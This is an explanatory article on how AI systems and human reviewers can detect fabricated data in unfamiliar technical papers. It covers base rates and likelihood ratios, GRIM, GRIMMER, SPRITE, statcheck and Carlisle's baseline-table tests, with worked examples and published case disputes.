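# Teaching AI systems to spot plausible fabrication in unfamiliar technical fields

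## The task: judging a technical claim without knowing the field

Fabrication detection is the search for invented data, results, sources or concepts presented as real. Journal editors, peer reviewers and research-integrity investigators do it with scientific papers, sometimes in fields they never studied. Language models face the same problem when a user gives them a paper, a report or a page of search results and asks them to act on it. A claim that reaches a model this way, rather than through training, is an in-context claim. Models now know a lot about most established fields, but they have little to compare a paper with if it is newer than their training data or comes from a subfield in which almost nobody publishes.

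Suppose a hospital pharmacist gives a model the report of a randomised trial in a rare kidney disease. According to the abstract, the drug halved deaths, and the pharmacist asks the model to rewrite the hospital's dosing note to match. The model has learned what a randomised trial is, but it has no background information on the usual death rate in this disease or the group that ran the trial. It can rely on the report and rewrite the note, or question the report and tell the pharmacist what looks wrong. It can also look something up, such as the trial's entry in a public registry, or decline to judge and leave the note alone.

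The best-documented harm comes from relying on research that should not be trusted. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 847 systematic reviews (surveys that gather all the trials of a treatment), each of which had included at least one retracted trial. Leaving out the retracted trials changed the size of the estimated effect in 16% of the pooled analyses and its direction in just over 8%. Models also pass on retracted papers. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. The reply recommended one study as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. *Can I trust this paper?* (Anikin, 2025) notes that many copies of retracted papers circulate online without a notice, so a lookup could have prevented this only if it reached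 the journal's own page or a retraction database.

Unfounded doubt also does harm, usually to an honest author or a patient who goes without a drug that works. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg’s Archives of Pharmacology* (2023) found that fake papers differed from a reference group in their authors' countries, and warned that screening on this feature could discriminate against honest authors from those countries. If a model instead declines to judge every unfamiliar claim, the pharmacist has to decide without help.

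### Fabrication, error, nonsense and surprise

A striking claim in a paper like this one can be a fabrication, an honest error, nonsense, or a surprising but true result.

Under the federal rule that the US Office of Research Integrity applies, fabrication means "making up data or results and recording or reporting them" (ORI, 2025). In a fabricated trial, for example, nobody treated the patients, or nobody counted the deaths. People also invent sources and concepts, such as a paper that nobody wrote or a syndrome that no doctor has described. The rule treats falsification, which includes altering or omitting real data, as a separate form of misconduct, though the two can leave similar traces in a finished paper.

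Honest errors can be just as large. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* lists some that would ruin a trial, including a breakdown of the computerised randomisation service, severe mistakes in the analysis code, and swapped drug and placebo codes. With swapped codes, a drug that doubles deaths appears to halve them. Times Higher Education's *Research intelligence* describes a pooled analysis of a treatment for knee pain whose implausibly large effect came from a basic mistake in transposing the data.

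A nonsense claim uses real technical words but has no coherent meaning, so it is neither true nor false. Suppose the kidney paper attributes the drug's benefit to "the osmotic entropy of the dose gradient". A pharmacologist would recognise every word, but no measurement could confirm or refute the claim. Searching for the phrase and finding nothing wouldn't prove it is nonsense, because a real concept introduced last month might not appear either.

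Or the drug may really halve deaths. FitzGerald (2025), in *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud*, recalls a case from his own work on COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers. His group found that the drugs reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, and suggested that this might predict a risk to the heart and blood vessels. By his account, the companies that sponsored the studies replicated the finding early, never published the replication, and publicly argued that the observation was invalid. He was right, but others were slow to accept the finding.

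Most checks cannot separate fabrication from honest error, because they test only the numbers, and the difference is in how the numbers came about and what the author knew. Suppose the kidney trial reports 212 patients, with 104 in one group, 98 in the other and nobody missing. The groups add up to only 202. This shows that something is wrong, but not whether a typist wrote 98 for 108 or an author made up all three figures and never added them.

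To go further, investigators need evidence from outside the paper. The ORI rule allows a finding of misconduct only if the evidence shows that the author more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice, and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error does not count as misconduct. The institution must secure the research records and interview the author, and it may not make any finding during the first inquiry.

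FitzGerald therefore wants universities and journals to handle validity and fraud separately. Most readers ask whether they can believe the data, and he thinks institutions could answer that quickly. Fewer people ask whether anyone committed fraud, and that investigation, led by the employer, usually takes years. The pharmacist is asking the first question, because the dosing note should not rest on wrong numbers, whoever is to blame. Motive still matters for what happens next. An author can correct a typing mistake without affecting the rest of the paper, but invented figures also discredit the other tables and often the author's other papers, since Anikin points out that a few repeat offenders commit a large proportion of data fraud.

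The same difficulty explains the modest aims of forensic metascience, which tests published papers for numerical, visual and textual consistency. In *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience*, Heathers (2025) describes an analysis as one or more observations about features of a paper, made to "modify trust by evaluating research consistency". He calls exposing fraud "simply the loudest consequence" of the work, not its goal. Heathers wrote the book for integrity officers, ethics committees, journalists and people doing due diligence, few of whom can know the field of every paper they handle. Motulsky's *Book Review* of it also notes that an inconsistency does not automatically prove misconduct. Wilkinson and colleagues say that nobody should use their own tool, a set of checks for clinical trials, as a diagnostic test for fraud, because a reviewer generally cannot rule out honest error.

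All this is probably partly legal caution, but it is also accurate. A model can defend the statement "these three numbers cannot all be right" using only the page in front of it, but it usually can't defend "the authors invented this trial" that way.

### Internal and external checks

A signal is an observable feature that is more common in fabricated work than in genuine work. It can be weak. *Retractions Revisited (2026)* used wording alone to separate papers retracted for fraud from genuine ones, with 60.7% accuracy from five features and 71.6% from a full dictionary of word categories. Both results are better than chance but too weak to justify a verdict on a single paper.

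An internal check uses only what the text contains, such as adding up the two groups or testing whether a reported mean is possible for the stated number of people. An external check needs something from outside the text, such as a cited paper, a registry entry or the raw data, and can settle questions that rereading cannot. Anikin recounts how the journal editor T. Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 articles with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 at once, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the reported results. This showed that the journal should not print those 40 articles, though not how many of them were invented. A model with no search tool and no way to write to the authors has only the internal checks.

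Those checks can work without expertise because genuine numbers are consistent with one another. A real trial enrols people, measures them, and derives every table from the measurements, so the tables automatically satisfy many constraints. Group sizes add up to the total, and percentages are fractions of the group sizes. Test statistics follow from the means, the spread of the data and the number of patients. Taller patients tend to be heavier. Randomly assigned groups differ by roughly as much as chance predicts. Someone who invents plausible figures has to satisfy all of these constraints at once, including ones they have never heard of, and every further table adds more.

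The person checking needs to know the constraint but doesn't need to know the disease. Many constraints come from arithmetic or general statistics, so they hold in nephrology as well as in consumer research. Kristin Sainani, who teaches statistics at Stanford, writes of such errors that "common sense and simple arithmetic are often all that's required" (quoted in Times Higher Education). Anikin lists other traces, including missing correlations between variables, too little variation, and randomised groups that match implausibly well. Looking for these takes some statistics, and often the raw data, but still very little biology.

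The argument is strongest against careless fabrication. If someone has a computer generate a complete set of patient records and then calculates the tables from those records, the arithmetic will be right. Anikin expects no obvious anomalies in such data if the algorithm uses realistic distributions, though the correlations may still be missing and the groups too alike. If someone takes a real dataset and changes the name of the drug, the data will still satisfy nearly every constraint, and only an external check is likely to help. Genuine papers also break constraints, through typing mistakes and careless rounding, so a failed internal check shows that something needs explaining but not what. A passed check rules out the clumsier kinds of invention but does little to distinguish a skilful fabrication from a surprising truth.

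### Sensitivity, false alarms and base rates

A check's sensitivity is the share of fabricated items it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine items it flags. The probability that a flagged item is fabricated depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of fabricated items among all the items examined.

Sabel, Knaack and colleagues (2025), in *Fake publications in biomedical science*, supply real figures. They tested a simple points rule for spotting the products of paper mills, businesses that produce and sell fake or low-quality research papers. The rule flagged 94% of 400 known fakes and 11.5% of 400 papers that were presumably genuine. They estimated that 5.8% of biomedical papers in 2023 were fake. Applied to 10,000 papers, those rates give these counts:

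| | Fabricated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 545 | 1,083 | 1,628 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 8,337 | 8,372 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

The rule misses only 35 fakes, but of the 1,628 papers it flags, only 545, about one in three, are fabricated. Genuine papers outnumber fakes by about sixteen to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. Sabel and colleagues call their false alarm rate low, and it may be low enough for a first screening.

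The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a signal by how many times more often it appears in fabricated work than in genuine work. Here it is 94 divided by 11.5, or about 8. Multiplying the odds of fabrication before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. The odds were 580 to 9,420, or roughly 1 to 16, before the flag and are about 1 to 2 after it, which is the same one-in-three chance. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however suspicious it looks.

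The base rate is usually the weak point in such calculations. *Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts* (2023) cites earlier estimates from about 2% to 28%, the higher one for potential fakes. With the same points rule, a flag would mean a 14% chance of fabrication at the lower figure and a 76% chance at the higher. The 5.8% estimate is also uncertain. Sabel and colleagues calculated it from the 16.3% of papers that the rule flagged in 2023, correcting for false alarms with a rate measured on papers from 2000 and 2010. If the rule flags 14% of today's genuine papers instead of 11.5%, the estimate falls to about 3%. The documents that users give to a model are also not a random sample of the biomedical literature, so their base rate could be quite different.

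Many detectors give a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an item. A lower threshold catches more fabrications but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random fabricated item above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two fabricated papers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the fabricated paper scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate of fabrication, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare.

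## Checking whether the reported numbers are possible

The simplest check on a paper's numbers is whether they add up. According to Motulsky, Heathers's handbook starts with such checks, like confirming that percentages total 100 when they should, and works up to tests that need a computer. They all test whether any real set of patients or answers could have produced the printed figures. If none could, the figures are wrong, provided the checker has understood what the paper measured and how many people it counted.

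### Totals, percentages and subgroups

In the kidney trial, the groups of 104 and 98 patients add up to 202, not 212. The same check works wherever a paper splits a group. The numbers of men and women must add up to the total, and the patients who finished and those who dropped out must add up to the number who started. An overall average must also lie between the subgroup averages, at a point set by the group sizes. Suppose the 104 patients on the drug have a mean age of 61.0 and the 98 on placebo have a mean age of 65.0. The overall mean is (104 × 61.0 + 98 × 65.0) / 202, or 62.9. If the abstract gives 66.1, at least one of these figures is wrong.

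A percentage is a count divided by a group size, so only certain percentages can occur. If the paper reports that 12.1% of the 104 patients died, that would mean 12.6 deaths. Twelve deaths would be 11.5% and thirteen would be 12.5%, so the reported figure is impossible. For percentages with one decimal, the check works in groups of up to about 1,000. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) includes a similar exercise for readers, in which 29.1% of 847 people reportedly agreed with a statement. This is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

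The degrees of freedom, which papers print in brackets after a test statistic, can also be checked against the number of people. In an ordinary t-test comparing two groups, they equal the total number of people minus two, so groups of 104 and 98 give t(200). If the paper prints t(196), four people are missing from the comparison and the text should explain why. All these rules have harmless exceptions. Three equal thirds rounded to one decimal place add up to 99.9%, answers add up to more than 100% if people could tick several boxes, and a common variant of the t-test produces lower, usually fractional, degrees of freedom.

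### Means of whole numbers

Brown and Heathers applied the same reasoning to averages and called the result GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. If every answer is a whole number, the total is also a whole number, and the mean is that total divided by the number of people. In their invented example, 28 students rate on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they believe that pigs can fly, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The check has four steps:

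1. Multiply the mean by the number of people: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32.
2. Take the whole numbers on either side, 145 and 146.
3. Divide each by the number of people and round: 145/28 gives 5.18, and 146/28 gives 5.21.
4. If neither result matches the printed mean, no set of answers could have produced it.

In general, if a mean M is reported to D decimal places for a sample of N people, there must be a whole number between N × (M − 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ) and N × (M + 0.5 × 10⁻ᴰ). In the example, the range from 145.18 to 145.46 contains no whole number.

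With two decimals, this range is N/100 wide. Once the sample reaches 100, the range is at least 1 wide and always contains a whole number, so every mean passes. The test weakens gradually as the sample approaches that size. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a mean with a random ending fails about 72% of the time. With 75 people, it fails only 25% of the time. Testing several means can make up for this. Brown and Heathers calculate that six wrong means from a sample of 75 would all pass only 17.8% of the time. In the kidney trial, with groups of 104 and 98, GRIM is almost useless for means with two decimals, although the percentage check still works.

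Many questionnaires average several questions into one score, which makes more means possible. The checker must then multiply the number of people by the number of questions. If each of the 28 students had answered three questions about pigs, the mean would come from 84 answers, and 5.19 would be possible, since 436/84 rounds to 5.19.

Overlooking how many ratings were averaged into each score can lead to a false accusation. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments by Wisman and Shrira on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic, Sakaluk, tested the means as if each man had given one rating and found several impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, and with the larger denominator some of those means became possible.

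The same commentary sets out the other conditions. The variable must consist of whole numbers, and age may not, because some researchers calculate it from the date of birth and keep the decimals. The sample size must be the number of people included in that particular mean. The checker also has to know how many decimal places the author kept. With 16 people, a reported mean of 3.4 is possible if the author rounded to one decimal place, but impossible if the author rounded to two and dropped the zero from 3.40.

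Rounding causes borderline cases. One trial of relaxation in cancer patients reported a mean of 5.67 for a group of 40. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which normally rounds up to 5.68, so the commentary counts the mean as a borderline failure. Brown and Heathers accepted a final 5 rounded in either direction, so the mean passes under their rule. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values, so the strict rule would have been right to flag it. The lenient rule still seems better for a model, because some statistical software rounds a final 5 to the nearest even digit and authors may not know it.

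To see how often published papers fail, Brown and Heathers searched three leading psychology journals for recent articles containing the word "Likert", the name of a common type of rating scale. They examined 260 articles and discarded 189, mainly because the samples were too large or the data unsuitable. Of the 71 articles that remained, 36 contained at least one impossible mean or percentage, and they rated the problems in 16 of those as substantial.

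Brown and Heathers then requested the data for the 21 more serious cases. They received data for nine, and all nine articles contained real reporting errors. Most were ordinary mistakes. Some authors had given the full sample size for a mean that left out people with missing answers, or had excluded participants without updating the count. One had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula, and others had copied numbers wrongly. In one article, some of the apparent failures were Brown and Heathers's own mistake, because they had missed that the score combined several questions. These nine cases confirm that GRIM finds errors, but they provide little evidence about fraud, since an author who had invented data would probably have been among the twelve who did not provide any.

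### Standard deviations

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far values typically lie from the mean. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extends GRIM to SDs. Anaya used a computer to list the variances (squared SDs) that sets of whole numbers can have. For each sample size from 5 to 99, the variances' digits after the decimal point repeated in a fixed pattern. The test first applies GRIM to the mean, then checks whether the variance fits the pattern, and finally checks whether that variance can occur with that mean.

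An algebraic version reaches the same kind of result without the lookup. If each answer is a whole number, so is its square, and the sum of the squares must be a whole number too. That sum equals

(n − 1) × SD² + T²/n

where n is the number of people and T is the total of their answers. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the sum of squares must also be odd when T is odd and even when T is even.

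Suppose 20 people give whole-number answers with a reported mean of 3.45 and an SD of 1.12. Their answers total 69, and the sum of their squared answers is 19 × SD² + 69²/20. The unrounded SD lay between 1.115 and 1.125, so the sum of squares must be between 261.67 and 262.10. The only whole number in that range is 262, but the sum of squares must be odd because the total is odd, so the SD is impossible. SDs of 1.11, 1.13 and 1.14 also fail because their ranges contain no whole number. The nearest possible values are 1.10 and 1.15, so an author who invents a plausible SD here is more likely than not to pick an impossible one. The test has the same conditions as GRIM, and Anaya notes that it works best when the sample and the SD are small and the paper reports many decimals.

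Scales with fixed ends allow another check, which also works in large samples. The SD is largest when everyone chooses one end or the other. For a scale from a to b with mean M, it cannot exceed

√((M − a) × (b − M) × n/(n − 1))

On a scale from 1 to 7, with a mean of 1.5 and 20 people, the largest possible SD is √(0.5 × 5.5 × 20/19), or about 1.70. With whole-number answers the true limit can be lower. A mean of exactly 1.5 leaves ten points to distribute above the minimum of 1 each. The SD is largest when one person answers 7, another answers 5 and everyone else answers 1, which gives 1.57. A reported SD of 1.65 would therefore be impossible, even though it is below the formula's limit.

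Heathers found a violation in a 2009 psychology paper by Gino, Gu and Zhong, who reported ratings of guilt on a scale from 1 to 5 with a mean of 4.61 and an SD of 1.64. The blog post *The data are on a 1-5 scale, the mean is 4.61* (2024) shows that the SD could not be much above 1.19 with that mean. The post and its readers suggest several explanations. Someone may have typed 4.61 for 3.61 and used the wrong figure in later calculations, the mean and SD may come from different versions of the data, or the scale may have run from 1 to 7. Someone may also have changed the mean deliberately. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is right, but checking the original questionnaire would at least establish which scale was used.

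When a yes/no variable is coded as 1 and 0, every answer is at one end of the scale or the other, so the SD always equals its maximum. The formula becomes √(M × (1 − M) × n/(n − 1)). If 30% of 50 people answered yes, the mean is 0.30 and the SD has to be 0.46. This check is called DEBIT, the descriptive binary test. An example in scrutiny, an R package of such tests, has 20 people with a mean of 0.35 and an SD of 0.18, where the SD should be 0.49. Heathers devised the test with Brown after an anonymous whistleblower sent them some criminology papers. He admits that it rarely applies, since few papers print an SD for a yes/no variable.

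### Rebuilding the data

When the mean and SD pass these tests, a computer can look for a set of answers that would produce them. *Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, describes a method for this called SPRITE. It needs the mean, the SD, the number of people and the ends of the scale. The program starts with any set of answers that has the right mean. It then raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, to change the SD but not the mean, and repeats this until the SD matches or it runs out of attempts.

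Suppose the paper reports an SD of 1.57 for the 20 people with a mean of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. The program might start with ten 1s and ten 2s, whose SD is 0.51. Changing one 2 to a 3 and another to a 1 raises the SD to 0.61. The only set of answers that matches the reported figures is eighteen 1s, one 5 and one 7. The figures are therefore possible, but if the paper also says that most participants gave moderate answers, that description contradicts them. Whether a possible dataset is too strange to believe is a separate question of probability.

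SPRITE can handle groups of thousands of people. It searches at random, so failing to find a dataset doesn't prove that none exists, though Heathers and colleagues report that it almost always finds one if there is one. Some versions return the closest dataset they found, which helps to tell a rounding error from a figure far outside the possible range. Programs that list every possible dataset can give a definite answer, but they take much longer as samples grow.

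### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05. Anyone can recompute p from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom. For t = 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom, p is about .036. A paper that reports p = .02 with these figures is inconsistent. If it reports p = .06, the error also changes the conclusion from significant to not significant. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) calls this a gross inconsistency.

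Their program, statcheck, does this automatically. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) format, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It also allows for rounding. For example, t(28) = 2.0 gives p = .055, which seems to contradict a printed "p < .05". But the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives p = .0498, so statcheck accepts the result. It treats tests as two-sided unless the article mentions a one-sided test and the figures would fit one.

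Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. It could read test results in 16,695 of them, which contained 258,105 p-values. Of these, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. Because a typical article contains many tests, 49.6% of the articles had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%). Some authors may round in their own favour or check welcome results less carefully, or journals may prefer to publish the errors that happen to look significant.

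The reliability of these flags became a public dispute in 2016, when a project ran statcheck on thousands of papers and posted the results on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, went through the reports on two of his own papers. Only 4 of the 18 results flagged in the first paper and 1 of the 17 flagged in the second were real mistakes. Most of the false alarms in the first paper came from a correction for repeated measurements on the same people. Researchers who use it report, by convention, the original degrees of freedom with the corrected p-value, so statcheck flags a mismatch even though both numbers are right, but it does not flag results that wrongly omit the correction.

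Nuijten and colleagues had acknowledged this weakness but thought it rare, since only 0.3% of their articles mentioned the Bonferroni correction, the best-known adjustment for multiple tests. Schmidt found the word "Bonferroni" in 7.6% of the roughly 800 papers on his computer. In their reply, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the statcheck team conceded that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but maintained that these did not explain the high overall error rate. They estimated the program's sensitivity to inconsistent results at 85.3% to 100%, depending on the settings, and its false alarm rate at no more than 4%. From the same validation data, Schmidt calculated a sensitivity of 51.8% and found that only 60.4% of flags were correct.

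The two sensitivities probably rest on the same 29 correct flags. Among the tests that statcheck could read, 29 out of 34 real inconsistencies would be 85.3%. Schmidt also counted about 22 more errors expected among 435 tests that statcheck could not read, and 29 out of 56 is 51.8%. So the program seems to judge most results correctly once it has read them, but it fails to read many. The 60.4% is also compatible with a low false alarm rate, because real inconsistencies are rare. Schmidt's own papers show that statcheck can do much worse in fields where corrections are routine.

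Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested the reading step with 187 short made-up results. Statcheck skipped results that had a semicolon in place of a comma, or an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It also mistook other statistics for chi-square, a common test for counts. When Böschen put each letter of the alphabet, in upper and lower case, in front of the same figures, statcheck treated 43 of the 52 results as chi-square tests. Böschen wrote a competing extraction program, but these faults are easy to reproduce. They matter for the pharmacist because Nuijten and colleagues found that few journals outside psychology use the APA format. If statcheck reports no errors in a kidney trial, it may only have found no results it could read. The calculation itself works on any paper that gives the test statistic, the degrees of freedom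 and the p-value.

### How much a failure proves

The two surveys suggest that a single failure is weak evidence of fabrication. About half of the testable psychology articles failed GRIM or statcheck at least once, and presumably most of those articles were genuine. Even if every fabricated paper also failed, the likelihood ratio would be only about 2, so one failure would at most double the earlier odds of fabrication, from 1:16 to 1:8. The likelihood ratio could be up to about 8 for a gross statcheck inconsistency, which 12.9% of articles had, and up to about 4 for substantial GRIM problems. The real ratios are lower because careful fabricators pass these checks.

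A checker can sometimes narrow down the cause of a failure by testing whether the other figures agree with the wrong one. Brown and Heathers describe two groups of 44 people with means of 5.36 and 4.77 and SDs of 1.18 and 1.22, which give t = 2.31. If the author types 5.63 instead of 5.36, the mean fails GRIM, and the printed means and SDs give t = 3.36 while the paper still reports 2.31. This mismatch points to a typing error made after the analysis. If the paper had reported 3.36, the mean would have been wrong before anyone calculated the t-value. That could still be innocent, as with the wrong spreadsheet cells, but Brown and Heathers think the authors would then "have some explaining to do".

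### What to leave to code

A program is better suited than a language model to checking the arithmetic, because it treats every figure the same way and leaves a record of calculations that others can rerun. A language model can work out 145/28 without help, but a long paper may contain hundreds of such figures. The model is more useful for the reading that statcheck couldn't do, such as finding the right sample size or noticing that the methods section mentions a correction.

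| Check | What the model finds in the paper | What code works out |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and percentages | Counts, group sizes, whether people could give several answers | Sums, and whether a whole count fits each percentage |
| GRIM and GRIMMER | Mean and SD exactly as printed, number of people and questions, whether answers were whole numbers | Whether a whole total and a whole sum of squares fit |
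| Largest SD and DEBIT | Mean, SD, number of people, ends of the scale | The largest or only possible SD |
| SPRITE | The same figures, and any stated limits on the answers | A search for matching datasets |
| p-values | Test statistic, degrees of freedom, one- or two-sided test, corrections | The range of p-values that rounding allows |

Current toolkits divide the work in a similar way. *metacheck* (DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of separate checks that use text search, R code and, optionally, queries to a language model. The June release (Scienceverse, 2026) includes statcheck. The developers, who launched a test version that month, write on the Scienceverse site that they begin each new check without a language model and keep any use of AI to a minimum. A newer R package, *effectcheck* (Feldman, 2026), also tests whether published statistics are consistent. Feldman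 warns users to verify its results independently.

Language models are still weak at reading the numbers. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) uses them to extract information from trial reports. Its output matched human experts' labels on 21 of 22 p-values, but on only 38 of 46 sample sizes, 35 of 46 summary statistics such as means, and 10 of 16 percentages. Some of the mismatches were due to the benchmark, because most of the numerical passages contained several numbers and the right answer was not always clear. GRIM needs both a mean and a sample size. If errors in the two were independent, Kurate would get both right only about 63% of the time.

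A misread number can make a genuine paper fail, so the model should check each figure against its source passage before reporting a failure. It should also copy the figures as text, as scrutiny requires for means and SDs, because storing 3.40 as a number drops the zero and GRIM then runs with the wrong precision. The 2026 commentary on GRIM recommends stating a failure together with its conditions. In the flying pigs example, the model would report that a mean of 5.19 is impossible if 28 people each gave one whole-number answer.

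## Checking whether the data are too unlikely to be real

Investigators use GRIM and statcheck to look for figures that cannot all be right. They also test figures that are possible, by calculating how often honest research would produce them. If 20 people each toss a coin ten times and all report exactly five heads, their figures are consistent with each other, but the chance of this happening is less than one in a trillion. The calculated probability is only as reliable as the assumptions about how the data arose.

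### Baseline differences in randomised trials

Randomised trials suit this kind of test because chance alone decides who joins which group. Most trial reports include a baseline table, which compares the groups' measurements before treatment, such as age, weight and blood pressure. Any differences in that table should be due to chance. Suppose ages in the kidney trial have an SD of 12 years. With groups of 104 and 98, the mean ages would differ by more than 1.1 years in about half of such trials. They would differ by less than 0.2 years only about one time in ten, and a t-test would then give a p-value above 0.9.

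In a randomized trial, p-values for baseline differences should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability that ten unrelated measurements all have p-values above 0.9 is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, but someone inventing a trial could easily produce such a table. According to *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, some fabricators make the groups very similar so that the paper will pass peer review. Others make the groups too different, probably because they don't know how much random groups vary.

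John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a way to combine the p-values when they are not all so extreme. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe the steps:

1. For each measurement, calculate the p-value for the difference between the groups from the printed means, SDs and group sizes. Do this in two or three ways, including a simulation.
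2. Subtract each p-value from 1, so that a small number means similar groups, and keep the version closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious.
3. Convert each number to a z-score, its position on a normal curve. Add the z-scores and divide by the square root of how many there are.
4. Convert the result back to a single probability. Values near 0 mean that the groups are too alike, and values near 1 that they are too different.

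Ten p-values of 0.95 each give a z-score of −1.645. Their sum divided by √10 is −5.2, which has a probability of about one in ten million. This is larger than 10⁻¹⁰ because it also includes tables in which a few measurements differ more and the rest match even better.

Carlisle applied an early version in 2012 to trials by the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions.

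### What breaks the calculation

Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the measurements are unrelated, and in patients they rarely are. Heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, so groups that happen to match on weight will probably also be close on blood pressure. If every pair of the ten measurements had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of ten p-values above 0.9 would rise from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁹. With correlations of 0.9 it would be nearly 10⁻⁶, and with perfect correlation it would be one in ten, because all ten p-values would be the same.

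Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, calculated how many false alarms this causes. They studied a similar test for groups that are too alike, with a threshold that should flag 5% of genuine trials. With ten measurements, it flags 15% if the correlations are 0.5 and 34% if they are 0.75. Assuming perfect correlation instead means the test virtually never flags anything. They suggest assuming a correlation of 0.75, which is almost certainly higher than in a real trial but still leaves the test some power.

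One of Fujii's papers, on 24 dogs in three groups, shows how much the result depends on the assumed correlation between measurements. Mean blood pressure before treatment was 130, 132 and 131, and the other seven measurements were about as close. Proschan and Shaw compared two of the groups and calculated the probability of such close agreement as about 10⁻⁵ if the measurements were independent, 0.0055 if their correlations were 0.9, and 0.14 if they were perfectly correlated. They considered even 0.9 unrealistically high, so the paper deserved further investigation under any reasonable assumption.

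Rounding can also make groups look more alike than they were. The dog paper gives the pressure in the right atrium of the heart as 5 in every group. The unrounded means could have differed by almost 1, about as much as chance typically produces in groups of eight, but the test counts the difference as zero. Carlisle's simulations are meant to allow for this.

Skewed measurements are a more disputed problem. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated skewed data and found that the p-values bunched together instead of spreading evenly, but Klang and Olsson cite other simulations in which skew made little difference. Yes/no variables are a worse problem because small groups allow only a few different p-values. Klang and Olsson left out all categorical variables.

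Pooling many trials does not remove the effect of correlation. Betensky and Chiou (2017), in *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values*, repeatedly simulated a set of 31 properly randomised trials with 17 measurements each. When the measurements had correlations of 0.5, tests that should have rejected 5% of these sets rejected more than 17%, and usually over 20%. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* describes a better method, which compares the p-values with those from many authentic trials instead of with a perfectly even spread.

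Klang and Olsson tested 568 trials that appeared in the PubMed database in February 2022. By chance, 10% should have fallen in the two extreme ranges, but 26.2% did: 7.9% had groups that were too alike and 18.3% had groups that were too different. When they assumed correlations of 0.4, the share with groups too alike fell to 3.3%, below the 5% expected by chance. Ordinary correlation could therefore explain the whole excess of similar groups, but not the excess of different ones. Some authors also confuse the SD with the standard error, which is the SD divided by the square root of the group size. If a paper reports the standard error as the SD, normal differences between groups look far too large. This mistake could explain 32 of the 149 extreme trials.

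Even a very small probability may have a cause other than fabrication. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, recalls that his test gave a value below 10⁻²¹ for PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet. The journal investigated and retracted the paper. The patients were real, but some had been assigned to a group together with their household or clinic, so the allocation was not fully random.

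### Numbers that are too alike

Random samples also vary in their spread. Simonsohn (2012) developed a test based on this in *Just post it*, after reading a psychology paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues. In one experiment, 45 people stood on a theatre stage, in the orchestra pit or at normal height, and poured hot sauce for a stranger to taste. The groups poured an average of 39.74, 85.74 and 65.73 grams, but their SDs were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

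An SD calculated from 15 people is only an estimate. Its standard error is roughly the SD divided by √(2n), here 25.11/√30, or 4.58 grams, so SDs that differ by about one gram are surprisingly close. Simonsohn measured their closeness by taking the SD of the three SDs, which is 0.54. He then simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing each group from a normal distribution with the same true SD. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced SDs as close as these. Assuming equal true SDs favoured the paper, because groups whose true SDs differ would match even less often. One result at 1.3% proves little, but the paper contained two more experiments with similar SDs, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had SDs that were as close overall.

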